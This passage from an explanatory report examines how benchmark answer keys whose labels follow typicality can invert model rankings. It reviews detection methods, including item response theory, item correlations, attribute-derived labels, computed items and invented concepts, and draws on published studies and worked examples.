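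Claude accepted its own example, and the page lists "yes" as the correct answer. In a consistency test, the only effect is that the error goes undetected. But if an evaluator reused the item as an ordinary test question, a model would lose a point for checking the arithmetic and answering "no", and gain one for recognising the familiar form of a textbook example. The main classification labels came from people, so this item does not cast doubt on them.

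### Criticism of the study

A search found one published criticism that discusses the labels, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It calls the use of labelled Reddit posts unorthodox but does not identify any label as wrong. It also objects that the study has no human comparison group, because students too can memorise definitions without being able to use them.

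In Lupyan's experiments, some adults broke rules they could state. This supports the second objection and weakens the claim that no human could give such a combination of answers. The experiments do not show that people would fail as often as the models did, and the post's writer doubts that people would.

The post also argues that doubling the failure rates makes them look worse. Doubling makes the 0.55 easy to misread, but it doesn't change the order of the models. The post's recalculation wrongly halves the rates for generation and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

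This benchmark's figures cover models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search found no results for newer models, which may behave quite differently.

### Blaming the key for a real failure

An evaluator who knows about scoring inversions can use them to excuse almost any low score on atypical items. Suppose the key is correct and a model gets 30% of those items right. Blaming the key means believing that most of those labels could be wrong, and a developer with a model to release has a motive to believe it. If the developer then "corrects" each label that differs from the model's answer, the key will contain all of the model's mistakes. The model will then score 100%, and the evaluation will no longer detect its weakness.

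Such an excuse is less plausible because language models show signs of relying on typicality, although the strength of those signs varies a great deal with the method of measurement.

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) tested models such as BERT and GPT-2 on 565 items that people had rated for typicality. It measured how much probability each model gave to the last word of sentences like "A robin is a bird". The correlation with the human ratings was between 0.24 and 0.41. A simple model that only counted sequences of up to five words did almost as well as some of the others, so part of the effect may come from how often people write such phrases.

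Later results are mixed. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked directly, gave typicality ratings comparable to those of human participants. The paper's own experiments, in Italian and on narrower categories such as kinds of bear, found low agreement between models and people. The weak correlations that Shani and colleagues found in embeddings also count against a strong reliance on typicality.

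None of these measurements shows that a model gets category membership wrong. A model can give "bird" a higher probability after "robin" than after "penguin" and still classify both as birds.

*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tests whether models adjust what they associate with a category when the context changes. It uses 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and being fast. A model should associate "fast" more strongly with airplanes that have strong engines than with airplanes in general, and less strongly with those that have broken engines. The paper compares the probabilities that models give the feature in each context.

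The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, ranked the strengthening context above the plain statement for 81.9% of the pairs. The largest, with 32 billion, did so for 49.7%, about chance level. Models of every size also had trouble distinguishing contexts that weaken an association from irrelevant ones. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the general statement more strongly. When they trained a small model on text that only repeated such statements, a strengthening context almost never raised the probability it assigned to the feature.

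The study does not test category membership, since an airplane with broken engines is still an airplane, although the result looks like reliance on a category's typical features and a decline with scale. The decline could also be partly due to how the study measures success, though this has not been demonstrated. The score compares the feature's probability with that of the most likely next word, so it cannot rise once the feature is the most likely word. If larger models are already close to that limit for "Airplanes are fast", adding strong engines to the sentence can raise the score only slightly.

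### A real failure that looks like an inversion

The results that most resemble a scoring inversion come from Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. They tested whether language models give a higher probability to a sentence about a possible event than to one about an impossible event. In one pair, a cure for a disease "was discovered by the guest", which is unlikely but possible, or "by the medication", which is impossible.

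The researchers tested 35 models on 154 English pairs, and also tested the models trained on Mandarin on 57 Mandarin pairs. The models did much better when the possible sentence was typical, with a doctor making the discovery. They also did better when the impossible word was unrelated to the context, such as "stamp". But when the possible word was unrelated to the context and the impossible word was related, as with "guest" and "medication", every model scored at chance or below.

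Larger models did no better on these pairs than smaller ones, and often did worse. For instance, the three smallest BLOOM models beat the two larger ones. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked ten Pythia models of different sizes through training. The models generally improved on the other comparisons as training went on, but on this one they never rose above chance, and the larger models, if anything, got worse.

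These scores alone would be good reason to suspect the answer key. If the labels follow resemblance to typical examples, a model that applies the definition correctly would succeed on ordinary items and score at or below chance on unusual ones, and smaller versions of it would score better.

The way the labels were made counts strongly against that explanation. Only something animate can discover something or issue a parking ticket, and the psychologists who wrote the original sentences made some of them impossible by putting an inanimate thing in that role. The labels follow from this rule, so no annotator had to decide whether each sentence seemed possible. If the labels had been based on how well a word fits its context, the correct answer would have been "medication", which the models often preferred, instead of "guest". The labels would be inverted only if the rule gave the wrong answer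 for most of the pairs.

The rule can be challenged because a reader might take an impossible sentence figuratively, or as the beginning of a longer sentence that makes sense. Michaelov and colleagues reduced the second risk by ending every sentence with a full stop. The psychologists who created the English sentences had also asked people to rate them, and the raters found the impossible ones significantly less plausible than the possible ones. The Mandarin sentences had no such reported check, but the results in the two languages were very similar.

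It is less clear that typicality misled the models. The two sentences in each of the hardest pairs both describe atypical events, and they differ in how closely the last word relates to the context. In a further analysis of the English pairs, typicality, relatedness and word frequency each affected the results when the others were taken into account. Typicality therefore appears to be only one of several cues that the models use.

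The researchers also chose models trained only to predict text, and measured those predictions instead of asking the models whether an event could happen. "Medication" often appears near "cure", so giving it a high probability may be a reasonable prediction about text even when the resulting sentence describes something impossible. The study is therefore strong evidence that these models' probabilities do not reliably separate the impossible from the merely unlikely, but weaker evidence that a model would answer wrongly if asked directly whether medication can discover a cure.

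## Can it be detected from scores and answers already collected?

An evaluator who suspects the labels are wrong needs a way to tell whether a low score is due to the labels or the model, without assuming the model is right. The items and the models' answers, which the evaluation has already collected, provide much of the necessary data. The most direct check is to have people judge some of the items against the written definition. Statistical methods that look for wrong labels using only the scores take less work, but they can fail in exactly the case where the labels have reversed the order of the models. As before, the derivations and invented examples are not published findings.

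### Judging the items on which two models disagree

Only the disagreement set affects which of two models scores higher, so the evaluator can ignore the other items. Judges should read each item in the set with the written definition and decide the right answer without seeing the gold label, the models' answers or the models' names. The crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study shifted their answers towards the suggestions they saw, and judges who see a gold label may do the same. Judges also need to be able to answer that the definition doesn't settle an item, so that borderline cases don't count as errors.

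The scores already show how often the gold labels match each model. In the 1,000-item example, the labels match the prototype-mimic on 140 of the 200 disagreements. The scores don't show whether those labels are right, so the judges assess that. If the lower-scoring model agrees with the judges more often than the other model does, the scoring is inverted.

A few items are enough to tell the two idealised models apart. The definition-follower would be right on every item, whereas if the models were equally good, one or the other would win all of the first six only about 3% of the time.

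Estimating *q*, the fraction of wrong labels in these two models' disagreement set, takes more items. The number of judged items needed to tell a given *q* from one half, where the order reverses, is

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − 0.5))².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both use the normal approximation. When *q* is 0.7, *n* is 46.6, so the evaluator needs about 47 judged items. The result is significant if at least 31 of those 47 labels are wrong. The formula assumes the items are sampled from a very large set. If the set has only 200 items, about 38 are enough.

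Comparing real models takes a larger sample, because each is right on some of the disagreements. In an earlier example, model A was right on 120 of 200 disagreements (60%) and still scored lower than model B. By the same formula, distinguishing 60% from 50% takes 194 items, so the evaluator might as well judge all 200.

The judges will make mistakes too. If they err at random on 10% of items, a *q* of 0.7 looks like 0.66, and the sample must grow from 47 to 75. Judges who go by resemblance are a more serious problem, because they will repeat the annotators' errors and find few wrong labels however many items they look at. Lupyan's participants showed that knowing the definition does not prevent this, so judges need to check each item against every condition in the definition, not just read it first.

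### Scoring every model on both keys

An evaluator comparing many models can apply the definition to every item on which at least two of them gave different answers. This produces a definitional key for all the items that can affect the ranking, and the evaluator can then rank the models by both that key and the benchmark's own. For some concepts, a program can write the definitional key, for example by checking whether a number is even or whether a game's payoffs are symmetric.

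A ranking can change a great deal under a second answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before other researchers revised the set and the second-highest afterwards. The revision dealt with ambiguous questions and wrong answers, so the example is not evidence about typicality, but it shows that a strong model can rank near the bottom because of the key.

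The example also shows a weakness of many second keys, which change only the labels someone thought to check and keep the original errors everywhere else. The researchers who revised GSM8K chose questions to check based on where models' answers varied. When Truong and colleagues chose questions by a different method, their reviewer found 16 more faulty ones.

With several models, the evaluator can also plot each model's gold score against its definitional score. If label errors are random and occur at rate *e*, the points lie close to a line with slope 1 − 2*e*, which is positive if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. In the earlier table of models that use the definition some of the time, the slope is 1 − 2*q*, or −0.4. Chance is much less likely to produce a downward slope across many models than a reversal between two.

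### Do the labels depend on typicality?

Two-key scoring can show that the order reverses, but it doesn't show that typicality is the reason. To test that, the evaluator can compare the labels of items that have the same answer under the definition. If the annotators applied the definition, a thin scalene triangle should be as likely to have the label "triangle" as an equilateral one.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 items are triangles, and 100 of the triangles and 100 of the non-triangles are atypical. The table gives the percentage of items labeled "triangle" under three explanations of the errors.

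| | 14% random errors on all items | Guessing on atypical items | Resemblance decides 70% of atypical labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical triangles | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Atypical triangles | 86% | 50% | 30% |
| Lookalike non-triangles | 14% | 50% | 70% |
| Other non-triangles | 14% | 0% | 0% |

Typicality usually varies by degree, so a regression uses the data better than four groups do. The evaluator can model the log-odds of the label "triangle" as

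*β*₀ + *β*₁*D* + *β*₂*T*,

where *D* is 1 if the shape meets the definition and 0 otherwise, and *T* is a rating of how much it looks like a typical triangle. If the errors are random, *β*₂ should be close to zero. A clearly positive *β*₂ means that, among shapes with the same definitional answer, those that look more like triangles get the label "triangle" more often.

Annotators who guess on atypical items also produce a positive *β*₂, but the two idealised models would then tie, so a positive *β*₂ alone is not evidence of an inversion. Only the labels in the last column reverse the models' order.

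The typicality ratings should come from people who did not label the items, because an annotator who has just rejected a shape may rate it as less typical to be consistent. For triangles, the evaluator could instead measure how much each shape differs from the triangle adults usually draw. Atypical shapes may also be harder to see. A very thin triangle, for example, can look like a line on a small screen. If a regression does not account for visibility, the evaluator could wrongly attribute the effect of poor visibility to typicality.

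### Using ability to find suspect labels

These checks all need people or a program to apply the definition. When a test has thousands of items, the models' scores can help researchers decide which ones to check first. If strong models keep failing an item that weak models pass, its label may be wrong.

Item response theory turns this idea into a statistical model. It gives each test-taker an ability and each item a few properties, and uses them to predict the chance of success. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, apply it to machine learning by treating classifiers as the people taking a test. In the version they use, the chance that a test-taker with ability *θ* gets an item right is

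*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* increases. The floor *c* is the chance of success by guessing, the difficulty *b* sets where the curve rises, and the discrimination *a* sets how steeply. Normally *a* is positive, so abler test-takers do better. As Cardoso and colleagues note, a negative value can point to a problem with the item, and in practice test designers discard such items.

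Ability can't be observed directly, so Cardoso and colleagues start by setting each classifier's ability to its accuracy on the test. They use these abilities to estimate the items' properties, then use those properties to estimate the abilities again. The ability estimates therefore depend on the same labels that the evaluator wants to check.

### A detector that uses 114 models

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used this approach to search for wrong labels in seven benchmarks with a total of 20,986 items. In four of them, the task is to pick the best of several answers to a prompt. The other three are multiple-choice tests of science and maths. The 114 models date from 2023 to 2026 and include six reward models, which are trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them.

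Land and Bikel added a fourth property to the curve, a ceiling *d*:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

The ceiling is the chance that an extremely able model gives the answer in the key. It should be near 1 for a sound item and near 0 for an item with a wrong label, because able models will give a different answer.

The method has four steps:

1. Remove 1,822 items that carry no useful information, mainly those on which every generative model gave the same answer. This leaves 19,164.
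2. Estimate each model's ability from 16,300 of these items. An item qualifies if models that do well on the rest of its subset also tend to get it right (a correlation above 0.2).
3. Hold the abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0.
4. Compare how well the two curves predict the models' actual results. The more the curve with a ceiling of 0 wins by, the more suspect the label.

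In an invented example, a yes/no item has *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5, and three models have abilities of −2, 0 and 2. With a ceiling of 1, their chances of matching the label are 52%, 75% and 98%. With a ceiling of 0, they are 48%, 25% and 2%. The probability that only the weakest model matches is about 0.3% with a ceiling of 1 and 35% with a ceiling of 0, so that result would make the label suspect. The real method also adjusts *a*, *b* and *c* to fit the results as closely as possible under each ceiling.

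The curve with a ceiling of 0 fitted better for 874 items. To check the labels, Land and Bikel gave the language model GPT-5.4 other strong models' arguments for and against each one. It classified 81% of the 874 labels as wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspect items, it classified 95% of the labels as wrong, not counting the debatable ones.

Some of the errors are obvious. In one maths problem, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key gives 150. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

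The 95% depends on the judgement of GPT-5.4, a strong model checking a method that looks for disagreement with strong models. Removing it from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking of items, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that this doesn't rule out biases the models share. They also read the most suspect items themselves, except those in the science test, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label they considered debatable.

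Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label is simpler and did nearly as well. Of the top 200 items, 91.5% had wrong labels. The number of models matters more for an evaluator with a small study. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 items had wrong labels, compared with 90% for panels of 29 and 71% for panels of seven.

In some cases the verdict depends on what the test is supposed to measure. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, tests whether reward models prefer style to substance. Its hard chat items pair a short answer with a longer, better-formatted one that contains a planted factual error, and the short answer is labelled as the better one. The detector flagged 32% of these items. Land and Bikel argue that the short answers are often too condensed to be useful. In one item that asked for a program, the preferred answer was a single sentence restating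 the task, while the rejected answer contained working code.

That label is hard to defend as a judgement of which answer is more helpful. But if the labels are meant to identify the answer that avoids the planted error, some of the flagged ones may be right, and the strong models may be making the mistake the benchmark tests for. The models' agreement with one another cannot show which criterion the benchmark should use.

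### A reward model that agrees with the wrong labels

Land and Bikel also looked at which models agreed with the labels their method flagged. On the benchmarks about preferred answers, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for its peers. The model also scores highly on the public leaderboard of one of these benchmarks.

Land and Bikel consider two explanations plausible. One is contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark's items during training. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public preference data, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not check for overlap because the developers have not released the training data for this version. The other explanation is over-optimisation, in which developers choose training data and model versions that do well on a particular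 benchmark.

They also note that a model may share a benchmark's labelling habits for other reasons. The prototype-mimic, for example, agrees with every wrong label on the atypical items without having seen any of them. A high rate of agreement alone therefore cannot show whether a model memorised the key or makes the same kind of mistake.

### Detectors that compare items with one another

Other detection methods don't need a curve for each item. A model is commonly summarised by its average score. Truong and colleagues prove that if this average contains everything the test reveals about a model's ability, success on one item can't be negatively correlated with success on another. An item with low or negative correlations with other items is therefore suspect.

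They ranked the items of nine benchmarks by a correlation of this kind and had experts review the 50 most suspect in each. Up to 84% of the 50 had a real flaw. This figure is not comparable with Land and Bikel's 95%. One of the nine benchmarks has only 252 items, so its top 50 is a fifth of the whole test, while 200 items are about 1% of Land and Bikel's. The experts also counted grading faults as flaws, such as a program that rejected "$7.00" when the key was "$7".

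One flawed item in a safety test was a request, written in slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman) who runs a technology company. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better, presumably because a story about birds doesn't stereotype people.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, also compare items in pairs. They measure how much of the variation in one item's results can be explained by a non-decreasing function of another item's results. They make the measure positive or negative to match the direction of the association, then average it over each item's pairs. An item with a wrong label tends to have a negative or unusually small average.

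On three AI benchmarks, this measure ranked a randomly chosen bad item as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one 86% to 91% of the time. Ordinary correlation did so 87% to 89% of the time, so the advantage on these benchmarks was small. The new measure did better on the human tests, and it can handle items with partial credit.

Both methods assume that one main ability explains most of the results. Truong and colleagues point out that correlations between valid items can be negative if a trait helps on one item and hurts on another. A habit of judging by resemblance is such a trait, because it raises scores on atypical items with wrong labels and lowers them on atypical items with correct labels.

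Hardy and colleagues recommend applying their method separately to each topic or subscale if a test measures several abilities. Treating the atypical items as a subscale, which might seem natural for a test built around a definition, would make matters worse if most of their labels were wrong.

### When the correct labels look wrong

A small example shows why. Two definition-followers and two prototype-mimics answer six atypical items. The gold labels are wrong for items 1 to 4 and correct for items 5 and 6. A 1 means the model's answer matches the gold label.

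| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition-follower A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Definition-follower B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prototype-mimic C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Prototype-mimic D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The prototype-mimics have higher totals, so they appear more capable. On item 1, models that match the label average 3 out of 5 on the other items, and those that don't average 2, so the item looks sound even though its label is wrong. On item 5, the same averages are 1 for models that match the label and 4 for those that don't, so a detector would flag the item even though its label is correct.

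Land and Bikel's procedure would do the same with only these six items. Its second step would keep items 1 to 4 for estimating ability and drop items 5 and 6. The prototype-mimics would then have perfect scores and the definition-followers zero. With those abilities fixed, a ceiling of 0 would fit items 5 and 6 better than a ceiling of 1.

A better statistic would not solve this. Suppose instead that C and D follow the definition, A and B go by resemblance, items 1 to 4 have correct labels and items 5 and 6 have wrong ones. The table of zeros and ones would be the same. Any method that uses only this table must therefore flag the same items in both cases, and it will be wrong in at least one.

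The same thing happens with the 200 atypical items of the larger example, 140 of which have wrong labels. In a panel of idealised models, the average correlation with the other atypical items is about +0.40 for each wrongly labelled item and about −0.41 for each correctly labelled one. The 60 correct labels therefore look suspect, and an evaluator who flipped them would make all 200 labels wrong. The prototype-mimic's score on the whole test would rise from 94% to 100%, and the definition-follower's would fall from 86% to 80%.

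If only 60 of the 200 labels were wrong, the detector would flag those 60 and the correction would be right. So for these idealised models, the method works only when the labels have not reversed the order.

The check for contamination fails in the same way. In the small example, only models A and B agree with the flagged labels, because those labels are correct. An evaluator would suspect these two models, which follow the definition, of having memorised the answer key.

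### Estimating ability from known answers

Estimating ability from items whose right answers do not depend on the annotators avoids this problem. For example, a program could generate shapes from coordinates, so that nobody has to judge whether they are triangles. Some of these shapes must be atypical, since the two kinds of model do equally well on typical ones. Models that follow the definition would score higher on these verified items, which would give reason to suspect the wrong labels on the other items.

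A few verified items are enough if the evaluator estimates ability from them alone, but the evaluator needs far more if they are added to the existing test. In the 1,000-item example, the prototype-mimic is 80 points ahead on the unverified items, and each verified atypical item reduces that lead by one. The definition-follower gets the higher total only after the evaluator adds more than 80 such items.

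Land and Bikel's scale partly meets this requirement. By a count of the subsets they list, about three quarters of the 16,300 items that determine ability come from maths problems with worked-out answers or from programs that researchers tested by running them. But they selected items by how well each one agreed with the rest of its subset, and did not verify individual labels. Some worked-out answers are also wrong, like the one about the apples.

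Suppose researchers added 200 atypical shapes to these benchmarks. Estimates of each model's ability would still depend mostly on the maths and programming items, so models that judge shapes by their resemblance to a typical triangle would not rank highest just by matching the wrong labels. The detector would then flag those labels, provided that models that are better at maths and programming also apply the definition of a triangle more often.

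A model that does well in one area may not do well in another. In Mancoridis and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 did best in game theory but tied for worst on psychological biases. If we judged its ability by its game theory results, its failures on the biases would count as evidence against those labels even if the labels were right. The larger ImageNet models were better overall, but they were also the ones that mostly matched the wrong labels.

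Land and Bikel found a similar pattern in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts. Their method flagged six of its 165 items. On these items, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on a plausible answer that differed from the experts'. Land and Bikel treated the experts' answers as correct, so they counted all six as false alarms. They note that the models' results can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that stronger models agree in missing. Someone therefore still has to judge each flagged item against the definition.

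### Detectors that learn from the same annotators

Northcutt and colleagues found candidate errors using confident learning, which trains a classifier on the labels themselves and flags labels to which the classifier assigns low probability. This works well for random errors, because they have no pattern for the classifier to learn.

Errors that follow typicality do have a pattern. A classifier trained on the 1,000 labels could learn that 70% of atypical items have the label that resemblance suggests. It would then give a probability of about 70% to each of the 140 wrong labels and about 30% to each of the 60 correct ones, so the correct labels would look suspect. As with probes, testing the classifier on new items makes no difference if the same annotators labelled them.

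Methods that compare annotators have a similar weakness. They estimate each annotator's reliability from how often that person agrees with the others, then give more weight to those with higher estimates. Suppose five people label 80 typical and 20 atypical items. Three go by resemblance and two apply the definition. The majority label then follows resemblance on all 20 atypical items. The three therefore look 100% reliable and the two look 80% reliable, so the method gives less weight to the only people who labelled every item correctly.

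*VariErr NLI*, the study of annotators' reasons described earlier, provides some direct evidence on how such detectors handle human errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four people label 500 items and explain their labels. At least a month later, the same people judged all the explanations without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

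About 15% of the labels were errors by this standard. Among the 100 labels that each detector ranked as most suspect, methods that followed a classifier's training found between 18 and 24 errors, little better than chance. GPT-4 found 46, and a count of the other annotators' approvals found 47. GPT-4 and the annotators had an advantage because they could read the explanations, while the classifiers saw only the labels. The best ranking sorted labels by how many annotators had chosen them and used a classifier to break ties.

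Weber-Genzel and colleagues did not study typicality. Their standard would miss any error that annotators stand by when asked again, and Lupyan's participants mostly stood by theirs.

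## What new labels or tests would expose it?

To find errors that the original annotators would repeat, an evaluator needs labels derived from the definition in a different way. A program can sometimes produce them, and so can people who answer narrower questions than "Is this a triangle?" The evaluator can also change the definition and work out how a model's answers should change. As before, the invented examples and calculations are not published findings.

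### Two artificial test-takers

An evaluator can build both the definition-follower and the prototype-mimic, which have so far been imaginary. The first is a program that applies the definition. The second is a simple scorer that looks up people's typicality rating for each item and answers "triangle" whenever the rating is above a cut-off, as in Hampton's threshold rule.

Both then take the test as any model would. If the scorer does better, a high score against this answer key does not show that a model knows the definition, because the scorer never used the definition.

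The evaluator has to choose the cut-off without looking at the gold labels. Otherwise the scorer gets an advantage that the program lacks. One fair choice is the cut-off at which the scorer accepts as many items as the program does.

A win for the program does not show that the answer key is reliable for every comparison. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are atypical, with 100 odd-looking triangles and 100 lookalikes, and annotators mislabelled 70 of the odd-looking triangles but only 10 of the lookalikes.

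| Items | Gold labels matched by the program | Gold labels matched by the typicality scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 800 typical items | 800 | 800 |
| 100 odd-looking triangles | 30 | 70 |
| 100 lookalikes | 90 | 10 |
| **Total** | **920** | **880** |

The program leads by four points overall. But if two real models both reject the lookalikes and differ only on the odd-looking triangles, the one that applies the definition will still score lower. The evaluator should therefore compare scores on each kind of atypical item as well as on the whole set. A near tie can mean that the set has too few atypical items to test the definition well, even with perfect labels. If only ten of the 1,000 items are atypical, the two scores can differ by at most one point.

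Researchers have built systems that resemble each test-taker, though for other purposes. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies political event coding, which turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. One baseline, an older system that applies the codebook through a decision tree, reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over all categories) of 0.824 against the human labels, while four language models averaged 0.633 with their best instructions. The older system's higher score is some evidence that the labels follow the codebook, but the system is not a pure rule-follower, because it uses a trained model to judge which statements each text supports.

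Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested a classifier that works by resemblance alone. It gives each text the most common label among the most similar training texts and uses no definitions. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, it scored about 0.76 by a rough calculation from the published figures, compared with 0.548 for a small language model, Mistral-7B, that had the full codebook. (These are F1 scores weighted by category size.)

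The classifier is trained on the annotators' labels, so it can learn any pattern they contain, including correct use of the codebook. This result therefore does not show that the labels follow typicality. A scorer that uses only typicality ratings is not trained on the labels, so its success is easier to interpret.

The program is often harder to build because it needs items in a form it can read, such as coordinates instead of photographs. It also applies only one definition. If the benchmark's makers meant a different one, as can happen with the two definitions of a trapezoid, its low score reflects the evaluator's choice of definition rather than the annotators' mistakes.

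### Items whose labels a program can compute

When a definition can be applied mechanically, an evaluator can add new items without annotators. For example, a program can list every even three-digit number whose other two digits are odd, like 798. These make up 125 of the 450 even three-digit numbers. The program can also draw a triangle by joining any three points that are not in a line, however unusual the result looks. If it then slices off one tip, the shape has four sides but still resembles a triangle.

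Generating the items also lets the evaluator control how far each one is from the prototype. Suppose a program draws 50 triangles at each of several sizes of the smallest angle, from 60 degrees down to 5. A definition-follower accepts all of them, while a prototype-mimic starts to reject them once they are thin enough. The evaluator can do the same for lookalikes by slicing smaller and smaller tips off triangles.

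A falling curve can also mean that the model has trouble seeing very thin shapes. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator can ask the model to count each figure's corners and straight sides, or give it the coordinates as text. If the model counts three of each and still answers "not triangle", poor vision is an unlikely explanation.

Computed items provide a ranking of models that doesn't depend on the annotators, but they don't correct the labels already in the benchmark. If a model leads on the computed shapes and trails on the human-labelled ones, the human labels are worth checking. They may still be right, since photographs and hand drawings could be harder for that model than clean outlines.

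Few concepts have definitions this mechanical, and imposing one can change what the test measures. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a rule such as counting a keyword is easy to repeat but usually loses part of the concept. A program that labelled every report containing the word "protest" as a protest would miss a march that the reporter called a rally, and would include a report of a company's protest against its tax bill.

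### Labels derived from attributes

If a program can't read the items, annotators can record the facts the definition depends on, and a rule can derive the label from their answers. For a triangle, annotators would answer three questions: "Is the outline closed?", "Does it have exactly three sides?" and "Are all the sides straight?" The label is "triangle" only if all three answers are yes. An annotator who thinks a thin scalene triangle looks like a splinter can still see that it has three straight sides.

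An annotator who answers several questions has several chances to make a mistake, so it matters whether the majority vote comes before or after the rule is applied. Suppose each annotator gets each question wrong 5% of the time, with all errors independent. One person's answers then give the wrong label for a true triangle 14.3% of the time. If five people each derive a label and the majority label is used, the error rate is 2.3%. If the five vote on each question first and the rule is applied to the majority answers, the error rate is about 0.3%.

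There is good evidence that this procedure gives different labels from asking people directly. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each of the four codes prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Mechanical Turk workers labeled 2,000 images or texts for each code, with 20 people per item in each condition.

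One group marked whether each feature was present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if it had any of the features. The other group read the code and judged directly whether the item violated it, then marked the features that justified their judgement. Logically, the two methods should agree.

The two groups differed in the share of people whose answers implied a violation, by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. The labels derived by rule usually had more violations. The proportion of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals.

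A single "yes" was enough for a violation, so stray errors on the features would also inflate the derived labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who had not seen the code reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Telling that group what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging whether a rule was violated give the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because a wrong verdict could harm someone. Their study did not measure typicality, so it shows that direct judgements depart from a rule but not that resemblance is the reason. This leniency would not apply to annotators deciding whether a shape is a triangle, because they are not judging a person.

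Labels derived from the attributes suit an evaluation presented as a test of whether a model applies a definition, while direct judgements suit one presented as a test of whether it rules as a human moderator would. Balagopalan and colleagues had the second purpose in mind and argue that direct judgements are the better target for it. They leave open which procedure is correct when the facts are ambiguous.

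Whether labels are derived by rule or come from direct judgements affects how models score. When the researchers trained models on labels derived by rule and tested them on direct judgements, accuracy fell by as much as if they had added errors to 20–40% of the training labels. An evaluator who wanted to test whether models apply the rule would draw the wrong conclusion from that drop.

A vague attribute such as "large" makes the derived label vague too, just as a codebook's labels are vague if it doesn't define "insult". For dogs, a weight cutoff would fix this. The results also suggest hiding the concept's name and the rule from the people who answer the attribute questions, because people reported the facts differently when they knew that a verdict depended on them.

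### Invented concepts

An evaluator can invent a concept that has no existing prototype. For example, the instructions might define a "dax" as a closed figure with exactly four straight sides, no two of them equal in length. Nobody has a picture of a typical dax, and a program can compute every label.

If the instructions include examples, the evaluator can create a prototype on purpose. Suppose every example of a dax is large and red. The test then includes small blue figures that meet the definition and large red ones that do not. A model that judges by resemblance to the examples will get both kinds wrong, while a model that applies the definition will ignore size and colour.

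In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) added an invented condition to familiar categories. They altered the codebook so that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and altered the document by adding a sentence about supporting elephants. The label should change only when both alterations are present. A model passed only if it gave the correct label in all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document. Both models they tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did poorly.

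Invented concepts don't test whether a model can set aside a prototype it already has. A model might sort daxes perfectly and still reject thin triangles, because it associates the word "triangle" with a particular shape. To check, the evaluator can give the model the definition of a triangle under the name "dax". If the model accepts a thin figure as a dax but rejects it as a triangle, the name caused the difference. If the answers match, the result is less clear, because the model may have recognised the definition despite the new name.

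### Changing the definition

Another approach keeps the familiar concept and changes its definition. Suppose a model sorts news reports under one definition of "protest", and then under a stricter one that differs only by excluding labour strikes. Every report it accepts under the stricter definition should also pass the looser one, and only reports that involve strikes should change their label. This test needs no gold labels for "protest", because the evaluator grades only how the model's two answers relate.

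Halterman and Keith proposed several tests of this kind for codebooks in political science. In one, they changed the order of the categories, which should make no difference. In others, they replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names among the definitions. The models they tested were sensitive to all three changes. In one comparison, deleting the definitions and keeping only the category names even improved the score.

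He and colleagues repeated these tests on directed political events, where the label depends on the details of the definition. Announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. With fuller guidance, macro-F1 rose from 0.457 for category names alone to 0.574 for short definitions and 0.633 for examples and rules for difficult cases.

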